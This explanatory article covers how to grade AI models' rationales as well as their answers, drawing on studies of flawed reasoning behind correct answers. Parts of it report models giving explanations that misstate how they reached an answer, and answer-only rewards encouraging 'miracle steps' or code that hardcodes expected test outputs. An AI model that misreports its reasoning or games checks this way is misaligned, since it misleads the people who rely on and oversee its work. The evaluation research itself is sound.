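# Grading AI models' explanations as well as their answers

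## What is being graded: answers, rationales and expected explanations

Most tests of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, grade only the final answer, by comparing it with a stored correct one and counting the matches. Models now routinely explain their answers, and some tests grade the explanations too. Grading explanations is hard, partly because "a good explanation" can mean that the argument is correct, that it matches what an expert wrote, that it convinces a reader, or that it reports what actually led the model to its answer. An explanation can have some of these qualities and lack others.

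Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), divides step-by-step reasoning into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The answer is the part that a conventional test checks, such as a number, a choice among options, or a yes or no. The rationale is the explanation that the model states for that answer, whether before or after giving it. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), uses this order to sort systems into those that predict and then explain, those that explain and then predict, and those that learn to produce both together. Step-by-step text that a model writes before answering is called a chain of thought, and researchers introduced it mainly because it raised accuracy. A chain of thought may or may not have influenced the answer that follows it, but a rationale written after the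 answer cannot have done so.

The reference rationale is the expected explanation. Someone on the tester's side writes or approves it in advance, and a grader compares the model's rationale with it.

### An example: is 91 prime?

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Any other whole number greater than 1 is composite. Take the question whether 91 is prime, with this reference rationale: "91 equals 7 times 13, so it has a divisor other than 1 and itself." Suppose that a model answers the question on four occasions. Each time it gives the correct answer, "not prime", with a different rationale:

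- A: "Seven goes into 91 exactly thirteen times, which makes it composite."
- B: "91 ends in 1, and every number that ends in 1 has a divisor other than 1 and itself."
- C: "91 is 100 minus 9, which factors as (10 minus 3) times (10 plus 3)."
- D: "91 equals 7 times 13, so it has no divisor other than 1 and itself."

Answer-only scoring, which ignores the rationale, gives all four full marks.

### Four properties that one grade can confuse

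According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. By this standard, a rationale is sound if its premises are true and its steps follow from one another.

A is sound. So is C, which uses the rule for a difference of two squares: 100 − 9 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13. But C leaves the reader to notice that neither factor is 1 or 91, and the grader has to choose whether to deduct marks for such a gap. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for the first false step in models' solutions to physics problems and did not count an omitted proof by itself as an error. C passes under that rule. Lee and Hockenmaier would treat the gap as a possible failure of coherence, their term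 for whether earlier steps supply what a later step needs. They regard coherence as more subjective than the other criteria, and point to two datasets whose annotators disagreed about whether the same trivial statement was a necessary step.

B is logically valid, because if every number ending in 1 had such a divisor, 91 would have one. But the rule is false, since five of the nine two-digit numbers ending in 1 are prime (11, 31, 41, 61 and 71). D begins with the right factorisation and then draws the opposite of what follows from it. If D's second half were true, 91 would be prime, so D also contradicts the answer it accompanies.

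An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so grading only the answer does not expose B or D. Real models also produce such arguments. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by three models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. Of these solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. About 16% of the right answers therefore came with a false step.

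Agreement with the reference is a separate matter, and it depends on what the grader compares. A gives the reference's factorisation in different words. C reaches the same two factors by a different method. B repeats the reference's closing words but omits the factorisation that supports them. D changes only one word of the reference, replacing "a" with "no", so a similarity score, which measures how alike two texts are, may well rank it above the sound rationales.

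Scoring rules can keep graders from mistaking wording close to the reference for sound reasoning. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical-physics problems, gives credit for a valid derivation that differs from the reference, and for an otherwise complete answer that contains an explicitly corrected error. An answer fails if a required argument contains an unresolved contradiction. By those rules C passes and D fails. When a response and the reference disagree, graders must also check both against the question before they blame the model. That seems wise, because Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions closely and found 16 whose official reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

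Researchers most often conflate the remaining two properties, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

Plausibility depends on the reader. B may persuade someone who thinks of 21, 51 and 81, but it will not persuade someone who thinks of 11. C is sound but may look like a trick to a reader who has forgotten the algebra. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly defines plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Researchers sometimes ask people for ratings of plausibility. Sun notes that for highlight explanations, which mark the input words that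 mattered to a prediction, researchers commonly use agreement with human annotations as a stand-in. This stand-in is imperfect because, if a grader used it on the 91 question, C could lose marks for its unusual route however convincing readers found it.

Faithfulness cannot be read off the page at all. Suppose the model had met the statement "91 is not prime" many times in its training text, recalled it, and then wrote A. The rationale would be sound, would agree with the reference and would convince most readers, and it would still misreport where the answer came from. Conversely, a model that really did apply the rule about final digits and then wrote B would have given a faithful account of bad reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, make the same point in general terms: a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. (They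 use "validity" for roughly what soundness means here.)

Comparing a rationale with a reference cannot measure faithfulness, because the reference describes how to solve the problem and contains no information about the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of models that handle images and text, quotes a warning against this mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement of explanation quality. They argue that people who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation, and that labels supplied by people reflect their expectations of what the model ought to do. Tests of faithfulness therefore usually involve changing the question or the rationale and observing the effect on the answer.

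Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its predictions. These unfaithful explanations are at least useful. In a courtroom, where a predicted risk of reoffending might come with a persuasive but false account of its basis, they think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome of all. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies the process and so loses some information.

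Lee and Hockenmaier found that many authors use "faithfulness" to mean logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to soundness. The text of D is enough to show that it is unfaithful in that sense, but someone would have to investigate the model to learn whether D is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

### Automatic graders

Having experts read rationales is the obvious way to grade them, but it is slow and expensive. Yeadon and colleagues had the resources for physicists to annotate only 174 of their 237 solutions. Most sizeable evaluations therefore rely on software for at least part of the grading.

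Some of that software uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands long, that a neural network computes from texts. The network is trained to place texts with related meanings close together, so a program can compare a rationale with its reference by measuring the distance or angle between their lists. However, two sentences about the same factorisation can be closely related even if they contradict each other.

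Entailment models address that weakness. They take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classify whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. With the reference as premise and the second half of D as hypothesis, the correct output is "contradicts". Entailment models can also grade without a reference. Lee and Hockenmaier describe some graders that use the question as the premise, to test whether a step fits the given information, and others that use the earlier steps, to test whether the next step follows.

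A judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. It may return a verdict on the whole rationale, locate the first faulty step, or assess a single step in the light of the earlier ones. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple design for grading answers. The judge receives the question, the model's answer and the reference answer twice, in a different order the second time, and each time returns 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact alignment. The program divides each score by 4 and takes the average. Changing the order reduces the effect of any bias towards whichever text comes first. Judges are flexible, but Nwadike and colleagues prefer a mechanical check wherever one exists, and regard a judge working from a rubric (a list of separate criteria) as a fallback that gives weaker evidence. The arithmetic in A, for example, can be checked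 with a calculator.

### Checking the grader

All of these graders make mistakes, so their users need to know how often. Usually, experts score a sample of outputs, and their scores are compared with the grader's scores on the same sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judges in medical applications, covers three widely reported measures: the plain rate of agreement, Cohen's kappa and correlation. In 13 studies that reported a rate of agreement between judge and experts, the rate ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83.

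An agreement rate of 0.83 can mean very little. In the physics data of Yeadon and colleagues, 130 of the 154 solutions with right answers contained no error, so a grader that passed all 154 without reading them would agree with the labels 84% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, explain, it is the proportion of agreement that remains after one removes the agreement expected by chance:

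κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O is the observed share of items on which two raters agree. E is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The grader that passes everything scores exactly 0.

The four rationales are enough to work through the sum. Suppose an expert passes A and C and fails B and D, while a grader catches B but lets D through. They agree on three of four, so O = 0.75. The expert passes half the rationales and the grader three quarters, so the chance that both pass one is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the chance that both fail one is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. E is the sum, 0.5, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Answer-only scoring passes all four. It agrees with the expert on two, E is again 0.5, and kappa is 0. (Four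 items are far too few for a real check, of course.)

Correlation suits graders that give marks on a scale. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 to 1, and Spearman's rank correlation does something similar for the order in which the scores place the items. Neither measure detects a constant bias. If a judge marks every rationale 0.3 points below the experts, r is 1 even though the judge and the experts never give the same mark. Han and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical harsh judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.95 with people's but a kappa of only 0.45. Of the 54 judges they tested, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and only 27 of those also passed their test based on kappa. Their judges compared answers with reference answers, so the figures may not apply to rationales, but the reason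 for using both measures still applies.

A common scale for kappa, due to Landis and Koch, counts 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, but these bands are conventions and authors do not always follow them. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, had four legal experts review 50 cases. It describes a kappa of 0.452 between the judge and the experts as "substantial", though this is moderate on the Landis and Koch scale. The rank correlation for the quality of logical reasoning was higher, at 0.71.

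Agreement between experts is a more informative yardstick. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports this comparison for judges that grade proposed scientific laws. On validity, the judge's kappa with the combined human label was 0.82, at the bottom of the 0.82 to 0.91 range for pairs of human experts. Human agreement also depends heavily on the question asked. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first false one. Human labels are therefore a much less reliable standard for a grader that must locate errors than for one that only passes or fails a rationale.

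The choice of sample matters as much as the choice of statistic. In one case from the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 judged medical concepts, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts but only 0.24 on deliberately altered ones. A grader that performs well on rationales like A may still fail on rationales like D, so the experts' sample needs to contain both.

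## What answer-only scoring misses

A model can reach a right answer without sound reasoning in several ways, and guessing is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a model uses sound reasoning to solve 60% of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the other 40%. A quarter of the guesses succeed, which adds 10 percentage points, so the model scores 70% and one in seven of its right answers is a guess.

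More generally, if a model soundly solves a share s of the questions and guesses among k options on the rest, then

score = s + (1 − s) / k

The last term, divided by the score, is the share of right answers that are lucky guesses. It is largest for weak models. With four options, a model that solves 90% of the questions scores 92.5%, and about 3% of its right answers are guesses. A model that solves 20% scores 40%, and half of its right answers are guesses.

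An examiner who sees only the score can estimate the share of questions the model solved as s = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), which turns 70% back into 60%. This corrects the average but doesn't identify which right answers were guesses. It also assumes that the model guesses at random among all the options. If the model can rule out two of the four options on every question it can't solve, it scores 80%, a quarter of its right answers are guesses, and the formula gives 73% instead of 60%.

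Open-ended questions remove most of the problem of lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. But the other ways a model can reach a right answer without sound reasoning also work on open-ended questions.

### Memory, association and harmless errors

Nwadike and colleagues illustrate answering from memory with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a person who has never met the term cannot derive it from the question. Such a question tests memory, so answering it from memory is fine. It becomes a problem when a question is meant to require reasoning and the model has already seen it, or a near copy,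 in its training text. In a milder form of this contamination, the training text contains thousands of questions of the same kind, and the model answers a new one by following their pattern.

A model can also pick the right answer through word association. Nwadike and colleagues quote a common-sense question in which Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include "populated areas" and "the desert". The link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right one. The options can also help a model whose working has failed. Zhang and Nguyen, in *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, found that when some models calculated a result that matched none of the options, they chose the closest.

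Sometimes a model works through a problem, makes a mistake, and still gets the right answer. One of Zhang and Nguyen's questions describes a chemical reaction and asks how many oxygen atoms its main product contains. The product is cyclohexanone, which has one. The model named a different molecule, with the wrong size of ring and an extra methyl group, but that molecule also has one oxygen atom. Asking for the name of the product would have exposed the error, so how much answer-only scoring misses depends partly on how much of the reasoning must be right for the answer to be right.

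### Six types of flawed solution in mathematics

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied what they call false positives, solutions that reach the right answer through unsound steps. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators, helped by an automated first pass, then examined its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the faults into six types.

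| Type | What the model does | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Applies a step without checking that it is allowed | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0; x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Infers a general rule from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes "for all n" | 21 |
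| Miracle steps | Writes the correct expression after disconnected or invalid steps | Suddenly states x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes something convenient that happens to hold | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which is the case that gives the maximum | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that the final answer does not depend on | Finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

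These faults are not equally serious, but a single rate of "flawed reasoning" counts them all the same. A solution that divides by x without checking for zero can often be fixed by adding one line, whereas a miracle step leaves no derivation to repair.

One solution can contain several flaws and still reach the right final answer. In an example from the study, the task is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a certain equation for every positive whole number n. The model tries two pairs, and both fail. It then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, and declares it a solution after checking only n = 1. While arguing that no other pair works, it treats f²(n), which here means applying f twice, as n squared, when it is actually n.

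Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps occur when the model already has the answer and jumps to it after its derivation fails. To test this, they made the model give only a final answer, with no working, and collected its 64 highest-ranked candidates. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other types of false positive.

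A hit in this test shows only weak knowledge, since the right answer may be the model's sixty-fourth candidate. But the hit rate is well above chance, because 64 different whole numbers cover only 6.4% of the possible AIME answers. Mang and colleagues doubt that the problems were simply easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones on a single attempt, even when it showed its working. They also argue that guessing and rough estimation should succeed much less often on OlympiadBench, where an answer can be a formula or a function, yet the hit rates there were comparable. That leaves memorisation from the training text as a likely contributor.

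The evidence for memorisation is only suggestive, and Mang and colleagues themselves describe the link as a correlation. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks at least as much like estimation as memory. The 63% for other types is also high, so having the answer within reach is not unique to miracle steps. Whether the model remembered or estimated the answer may not matter much to a grader, because in either case the stated derivation did not produce it.

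Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of the time on 32 questions. GPT-5 produced false positives on 4 of 29, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 of 26 and o4-mini on 12 of 25. These are not general error rates, because they chose questions with known unsound routes to the right answer. Their small model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and every one of those correct answers was a false positive. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 6% to 31% for GPT-5 and from about 30% to 67% for o4-mini. Still, the results show that larger models had the same fault in 2025.

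Training that rewards only the answer rewards miracle steps as much as proofs, so Mang and colleagues trained a second copy of the small model with a different reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as an explicit check that each operation was allowed, and a separately trained scorer used the rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10. They counted an AIME 2024 problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had the right answer and a derivation that Gemini accepted. By this standard, the answer-trained model solved 26.7% of the problems and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6%.

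Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, but outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to the longer, more detailed derivations that the rubric encouraged, which create more chances for harmless mistakes. That seems plausible, and it means an error count can rise while the reasoning improves.

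Gemini's verdicts matched human labels well, with an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged solutions that really were flawed, and recall, the share of flawed solutions that were flagged.) But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, one wrongly accepted derivation is enough to count the problem as solved, so the figures of 26.7% and 62.6% may both be too high. Gemini also supplied both the rubrics and the scores the scorer learned from, so the improvement may come as much from having a strong teacher model as from the rubric format. Of the solutions to which the scorer gave full marks, 17.6% were still false positives.

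### Right diagnoses with wrong descriptions

Mathematics is unusual in that a flawed derivation is often plain on the page. In medicine the flaw may lie in what the model claims to see. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could handle images, on 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each question shows one or more clinical images and offers five possible answers. GPT-4V chose correctly on 81.6% of them. Physicians answering questions in their own specialties, without looking anything up, managed 77.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant. (With outside resources, the physicians reached 95.2%.)

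Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4V to write its rationale in three sections: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning. The physicians graded each section with the journal's explanation in front of them. When GPT-4V chose the right answer, 35.5% of its rationales had a flaw in at least one section, with flaws in 27.2% of the image descriptions, 12.4% of the reasoning sections and 8.9% of the medical knowledge sections. In one case the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions seen from different angles came from the same disease.

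Blind guessing explains little of this. With five options and a score of 81.6%, lucky guesses account for about 6% of the right answers by the formula above. More likely, the model often got enough information from the question, the options and part of the image to choose correctly, but described the rest of the image badly.

The 35.5% rate should be treated with some caution, because only one physician graded each question. When other physicians regraded 34 of the cases, agreement was lowest on the image descriptions, the section with the most flaws (kappa was 0.47, compared with 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.70 for reasoning). Jin and colleagues also found that physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more hidden flaws (a rank correlation of 0.92 across specialties). If better physicians notice more flaws, 35.5% may be an underestimate.

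GPT-4V is now outdated, and later work reports a wide range of rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers, depending on the model and the definition of a flaw. At the high end, *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 reasoning traces and reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Those models are old and weak by 2026 standards, and reasoning counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the study's own measure. The rates were higher on questions that depend on factual knowledge (68% on average) than on grade-school arithmetic (55%). Oddly, the strongest of the three models had the highest rate, possibly because it wrote longer rationales with more room for error.

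The rates are lower for stronger models. Yeadon and colleagues' figure for difficult physics questions was about 16% of right answers. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to find defects in reasoning, gives a comparable figure for mathematics. The model under test, nemotron-3-super, answered 80% of the AIME 2026 problems correctly. Its solutions with right answers averaged 0.99 defects each, 0.17 of them fatal, so at most 17% of those solutions contained a fatal defect. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal. Whether an answer is right is therefore a good indicator of the quality of the reasoning, but scoring only the answer misses some bad reasoning and nearly all minor slips.

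### Joint scores

The obvious remedy is a joint score, which gives full credit only when both the answer and the rationale pass. Two benchmarks from 2018 used joint scores that checked a system's evidence rather than its reasoning. In FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, a system labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites sentences from Wikipedia. For supported or refuted claims, the FEVER score gives credit only if the label is right and the cited sentences include at least one complete set of the evidence that annotators recorded. For claims that lack enough information, only the label counts.

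HotpotQA contains questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and annotators have marked the sentences that supply those facts. Its joint F1 gives partial credit. The scoring program first computes precision and recall for the answer, by the words it shares with the correct one, and for the cited sentences. It then multiplies the two precisions together, multiplies the two recalls together, and computes F1 from the products:

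joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Suppose a system gives exactly the right answer and cites four sentences, including both sentences that the annotators marked. Its answer precision and recall are both 1, its evidence precision is 0.5 and its evidence recall is 1. The joint F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If the answer shares no words with the correct one, the joint F1 is 0, however good the evidence is.

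Both scores expose a system that answers from memory and cites irrelevant sentences. But a system can cite all the right sentences and still combine them wrongly, and neither score would show the mistake.

IneqMath extends joint scoring to the steps of a solution. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, commissioned 200 new test problems about inequalities from medallists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the problems were unlikely to be in models' training data. Each problem asks for either the best possible constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, such as "less than or equal to", which makes the answers easy to check. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five judges. One compares the final answer with the reference, and the others check for conclusions drawn from a few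 example values, missing or unjustified steps, inappropriate rounding, and arithmetic errors.

The table below shows results for nine of the 29 models, with reasoning models' output capped at 10,000 tokens (word fragments). The last column is overall accuracy divided by answer accuracy.

| Model | Answer accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | Right answers that passed every step judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
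| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 | 24 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 9.5 | 15 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 54.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 3.0 | 8 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 6.0 | 86 |

The ranking depends heavily on which score is used. Grok 3 mini comes first on answers, while o3, which answered about half as many problems correctly, comes first overall. The token cap probably explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7%, since the model often needed more tokens to finish. With a higher cap, o3 rose to about 31% overall, but o1 stayed at 8% whether it had 5,000 tokens or 40,000, so the cap was not what held its score down. In a separate experiment on 40 of the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 43% to 48% after Sheng and colleagues asked it to criticise its own solutions.

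Although more than 80% of o1's right answers were marked as having bad reasoning, the share that rest on false reasoning is probably smaller. The judge that looks for missing steps failed 85% of solutions on average, far more than any other judge, and a missing step may well be true. Rationale C on the 91 question might fail such a judge because of its small gap. Yeadon and colleagues' more lenient rule on omitted proofs probably accounts for part of the difference between their 16% and the IneqMath rates. The strict rule is reasonable for a benchmark about proofs, since a proof with a gap is incomplete, and Sheng and colleagues had asked the models for rigorous steps.

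The judges agreed well with people on the development problems, with accuracies of 0.91 to 1.00, except for the arithmetic judge at 0.71. That judge marked only 6.8% of test solutions as failing, so even if many of those marks were wrong, they could not have lowered the overall accuracies much.

### How much of the gap is guessing?

Zhang and Nguyen, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), applied a joint score to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They tested 21 models from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta on 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 500 exam-style questions about AWS products. The models had to explain their choices and were told that the explanations counted. For each right answer, a judge compared the explanation with the reference rationale three times, marking it true or false each time, and the majority verdict was used. The full score is the share of all questions on which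 both the answer and the explanation were right.

Every model lost between 9 and 45 percentage points. Zhang and Nguyen conclude that multiple-choice benchmarks are less saturated than they look. But any model that guesses will lose some points, and the guessing formula gives the expected loss. The third column below is the share of GPQA questions each model would have solved soundly if it had guessed blindly among four options on all the others.

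| Model (no worked examples in the prompt) | Answer score (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) | Full score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 48.9 | 31.9 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9 | 31.9 | 22.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 38.4 | 17.9 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

For 14 of the 21 models, the corrected score is within about two points of the full score, so a simple correction for guessing predicts the GPQA result fairly well without anyone reading an explanation. This does not prove that the models were guessing, because other mixtures of good and bad reasoning could produce the same totals. The correction also doesn't work for every model. Claude Opus 3 and Llama 3.3 70B had the same answer score, so only the judge's grading of their explanations could distinguish them.

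Guessing explains much less of the drop from answer score to full score on the AWS questions. Llama 3.3 70B answered 70.4% correctly, or about 60% after correcting for guessing if every question is treated as having four options, but its full score was 25.0%. Some of this loss may come from incomplete explanations, since an explanation had to cover why the rejected options were wrong as well as why the chosen one was right, and the published prompt set a limit of four or five sentences. On GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B's loss shrank from 26.3 points to 19.9 when Zhang and Nguyen added five worked examples with reasoning to the prompt, but some smaller models lost more than before. The design also has a conflict of interest, since Claude Sonnet 4 both judged the GPQA explanations and took the test, where it had one of the smallest losses.

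### Does the gap close for the best models?

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) provides the best evidence that it shrinks. In one task, a model reads a formal proof in propositional logic and decides whether it is correct. If the model says the proof is wrong, it must also identify the faulty step. A program can check this, so no judge is involved. The paper reports one accuracy for the verdict alone and another that also requires the right step.

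The strongest models scored almost as well when they also had to identify the faulty step as when only their verdicts were graded. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98% to 96%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 95% to 93%. Weaker models' scores fell by more than half, from 29% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 18% to 2% for GPT-4o.

However, the design keeps the gap small. A model that calls a proof correct does not have to justify its answer, and only 53 of the 300 proofs were incorrect. The two accuracies therefore cannot differ by more than about 18 points, and a model that called every proof correct would score 82% on both. Comparing the accuracies on only the 53 incorrect proofs is more informative.

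| Model (incorrect proofs only) | Verdict alone (%) | Verdict and faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 64 |
| o3-mini | 89 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 2 |

The gap does narrow as models become more capable, from 98 points for DeepSeek-V3, which called every proof wrong, to 7 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. But GPT-5.2 found the faulty step in only about 70% of the incorrect proofs it rejected. The result carries over only partly to ordinary rationales, because the verdict is a yes or no, which is easy to get right by luck or bias, and because the task is to check a proof rather than to solve a problem and explain the solution.

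Model-written proofs still need more than an answer check. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a filter that combines a check of the final answer with a separate check that the reasoning justifies it. The filter agreed with GPT-5.4, used as an independent judge, significantly better than either check alone, but it was still too lenient. Manual inspection of the 17 solutions where the filter and GPT-5.4 disagreed found the filter wrong on 13. It had passed 10 of those when it should have rejected them, and many of the 10 were incomplete but on the right track.

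### When answer-only scoring is good enough

Answer-only scoring takes little work, and it avoids the mistakes that judges make when they read rationales. It is a reasonable choice when people will use only the answer and a model is unlikely to get it right by luck. Luck is fairly unlikely to help on new questions with open-ended answers. Testers can change the numbers or names in old questions so that memorised answers are no longer correct. For multiple-choice tests, the correction for guessing is a sensible minimum.

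Answer-only scoring also works for coarse comparisons. In *Reasoning Jury*, fatal defects were much more common in wrong solutions than in right ones, which suggests that a model with far more right answers usually reasons better too. That inference is unreliable for models with similar scores, as the results for Claude Opus 3 and Llama 3.3 70B show.

Grading the explanation matters most when it is part of the product, as with a proof or a description of a scan that a clinician relies on. It also matters in training, because rewarding right answers reinforces whatever method produced them. Mang and colleagues point out that the problem is not confined to mathematics, since a program can pass its tests by having the expected outputs written into it.

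Developers who want to repair a model also need to know how it reached its wrong answers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, note that the same wrong answer can come from an unsupported premise, an invalid inference or an earlier error that the model reused. An unsupported premise may call for better access to evidence, and an invalid inference for a correction to one step. Answer-only scoring also gives the same zero to a model that misread an image but reasoned coherently from it as to one that read the image correctly but reasoned badly.

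## Where the expected explanation comes from

Reference rationales usually come from crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), from experts in the subject, or from a language model that receives the correct answer and explains it. Crowdworkers cost less than experts, and models cost less than either. Rationales from all three sources need checking, because a mistake in one can distort every grade that depends on it.

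### Crowdworkers

Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, probably the best-known collection of human-written explanations, in 2018. It builds on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Workers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that justified the label, and then explained the label in their own words. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man in an oven mitt who is about to cook some meat, and the second says he is cooking something to eat. The worker explained that meat is food and that an oven mitt implies hot utensils. The remark about the mitt adds little, since the first sentence already says he is about to cook.

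Two other collections explain the answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In CoS-E, the earlier one, many explanations are ungrammatical or nearly empty. For a question about the result of applying for a job, the full explanation is "being employed applying for job". Similarity to that text doesn't show that a model's explanation is good. For ECQA, a later improvement, workers were told to also explain why the other options were wrong.

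*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compares crowdworkers' explanations with a model's. The researchers gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, 8 to 24 worked examples and a question with its correct answer, and had it write an explanation. For 250 items per dataset, three readers compared GPT-3's explanation with the crowdworker's explanation in the dataset. The researchers ran the comparison twice, first with worked examples from the dataset and then with examples they had written themselves.

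| Dataset | Source of worked examples | Preferred crowdworker (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Dataset | 20.3 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| ECQA | Dataset | 52.7 | 12.9 | 34.4 |
| ECQA | Researchers | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 |
| e-SNLI | Dataset | 63.6 | 11.6 | 24.8 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 |

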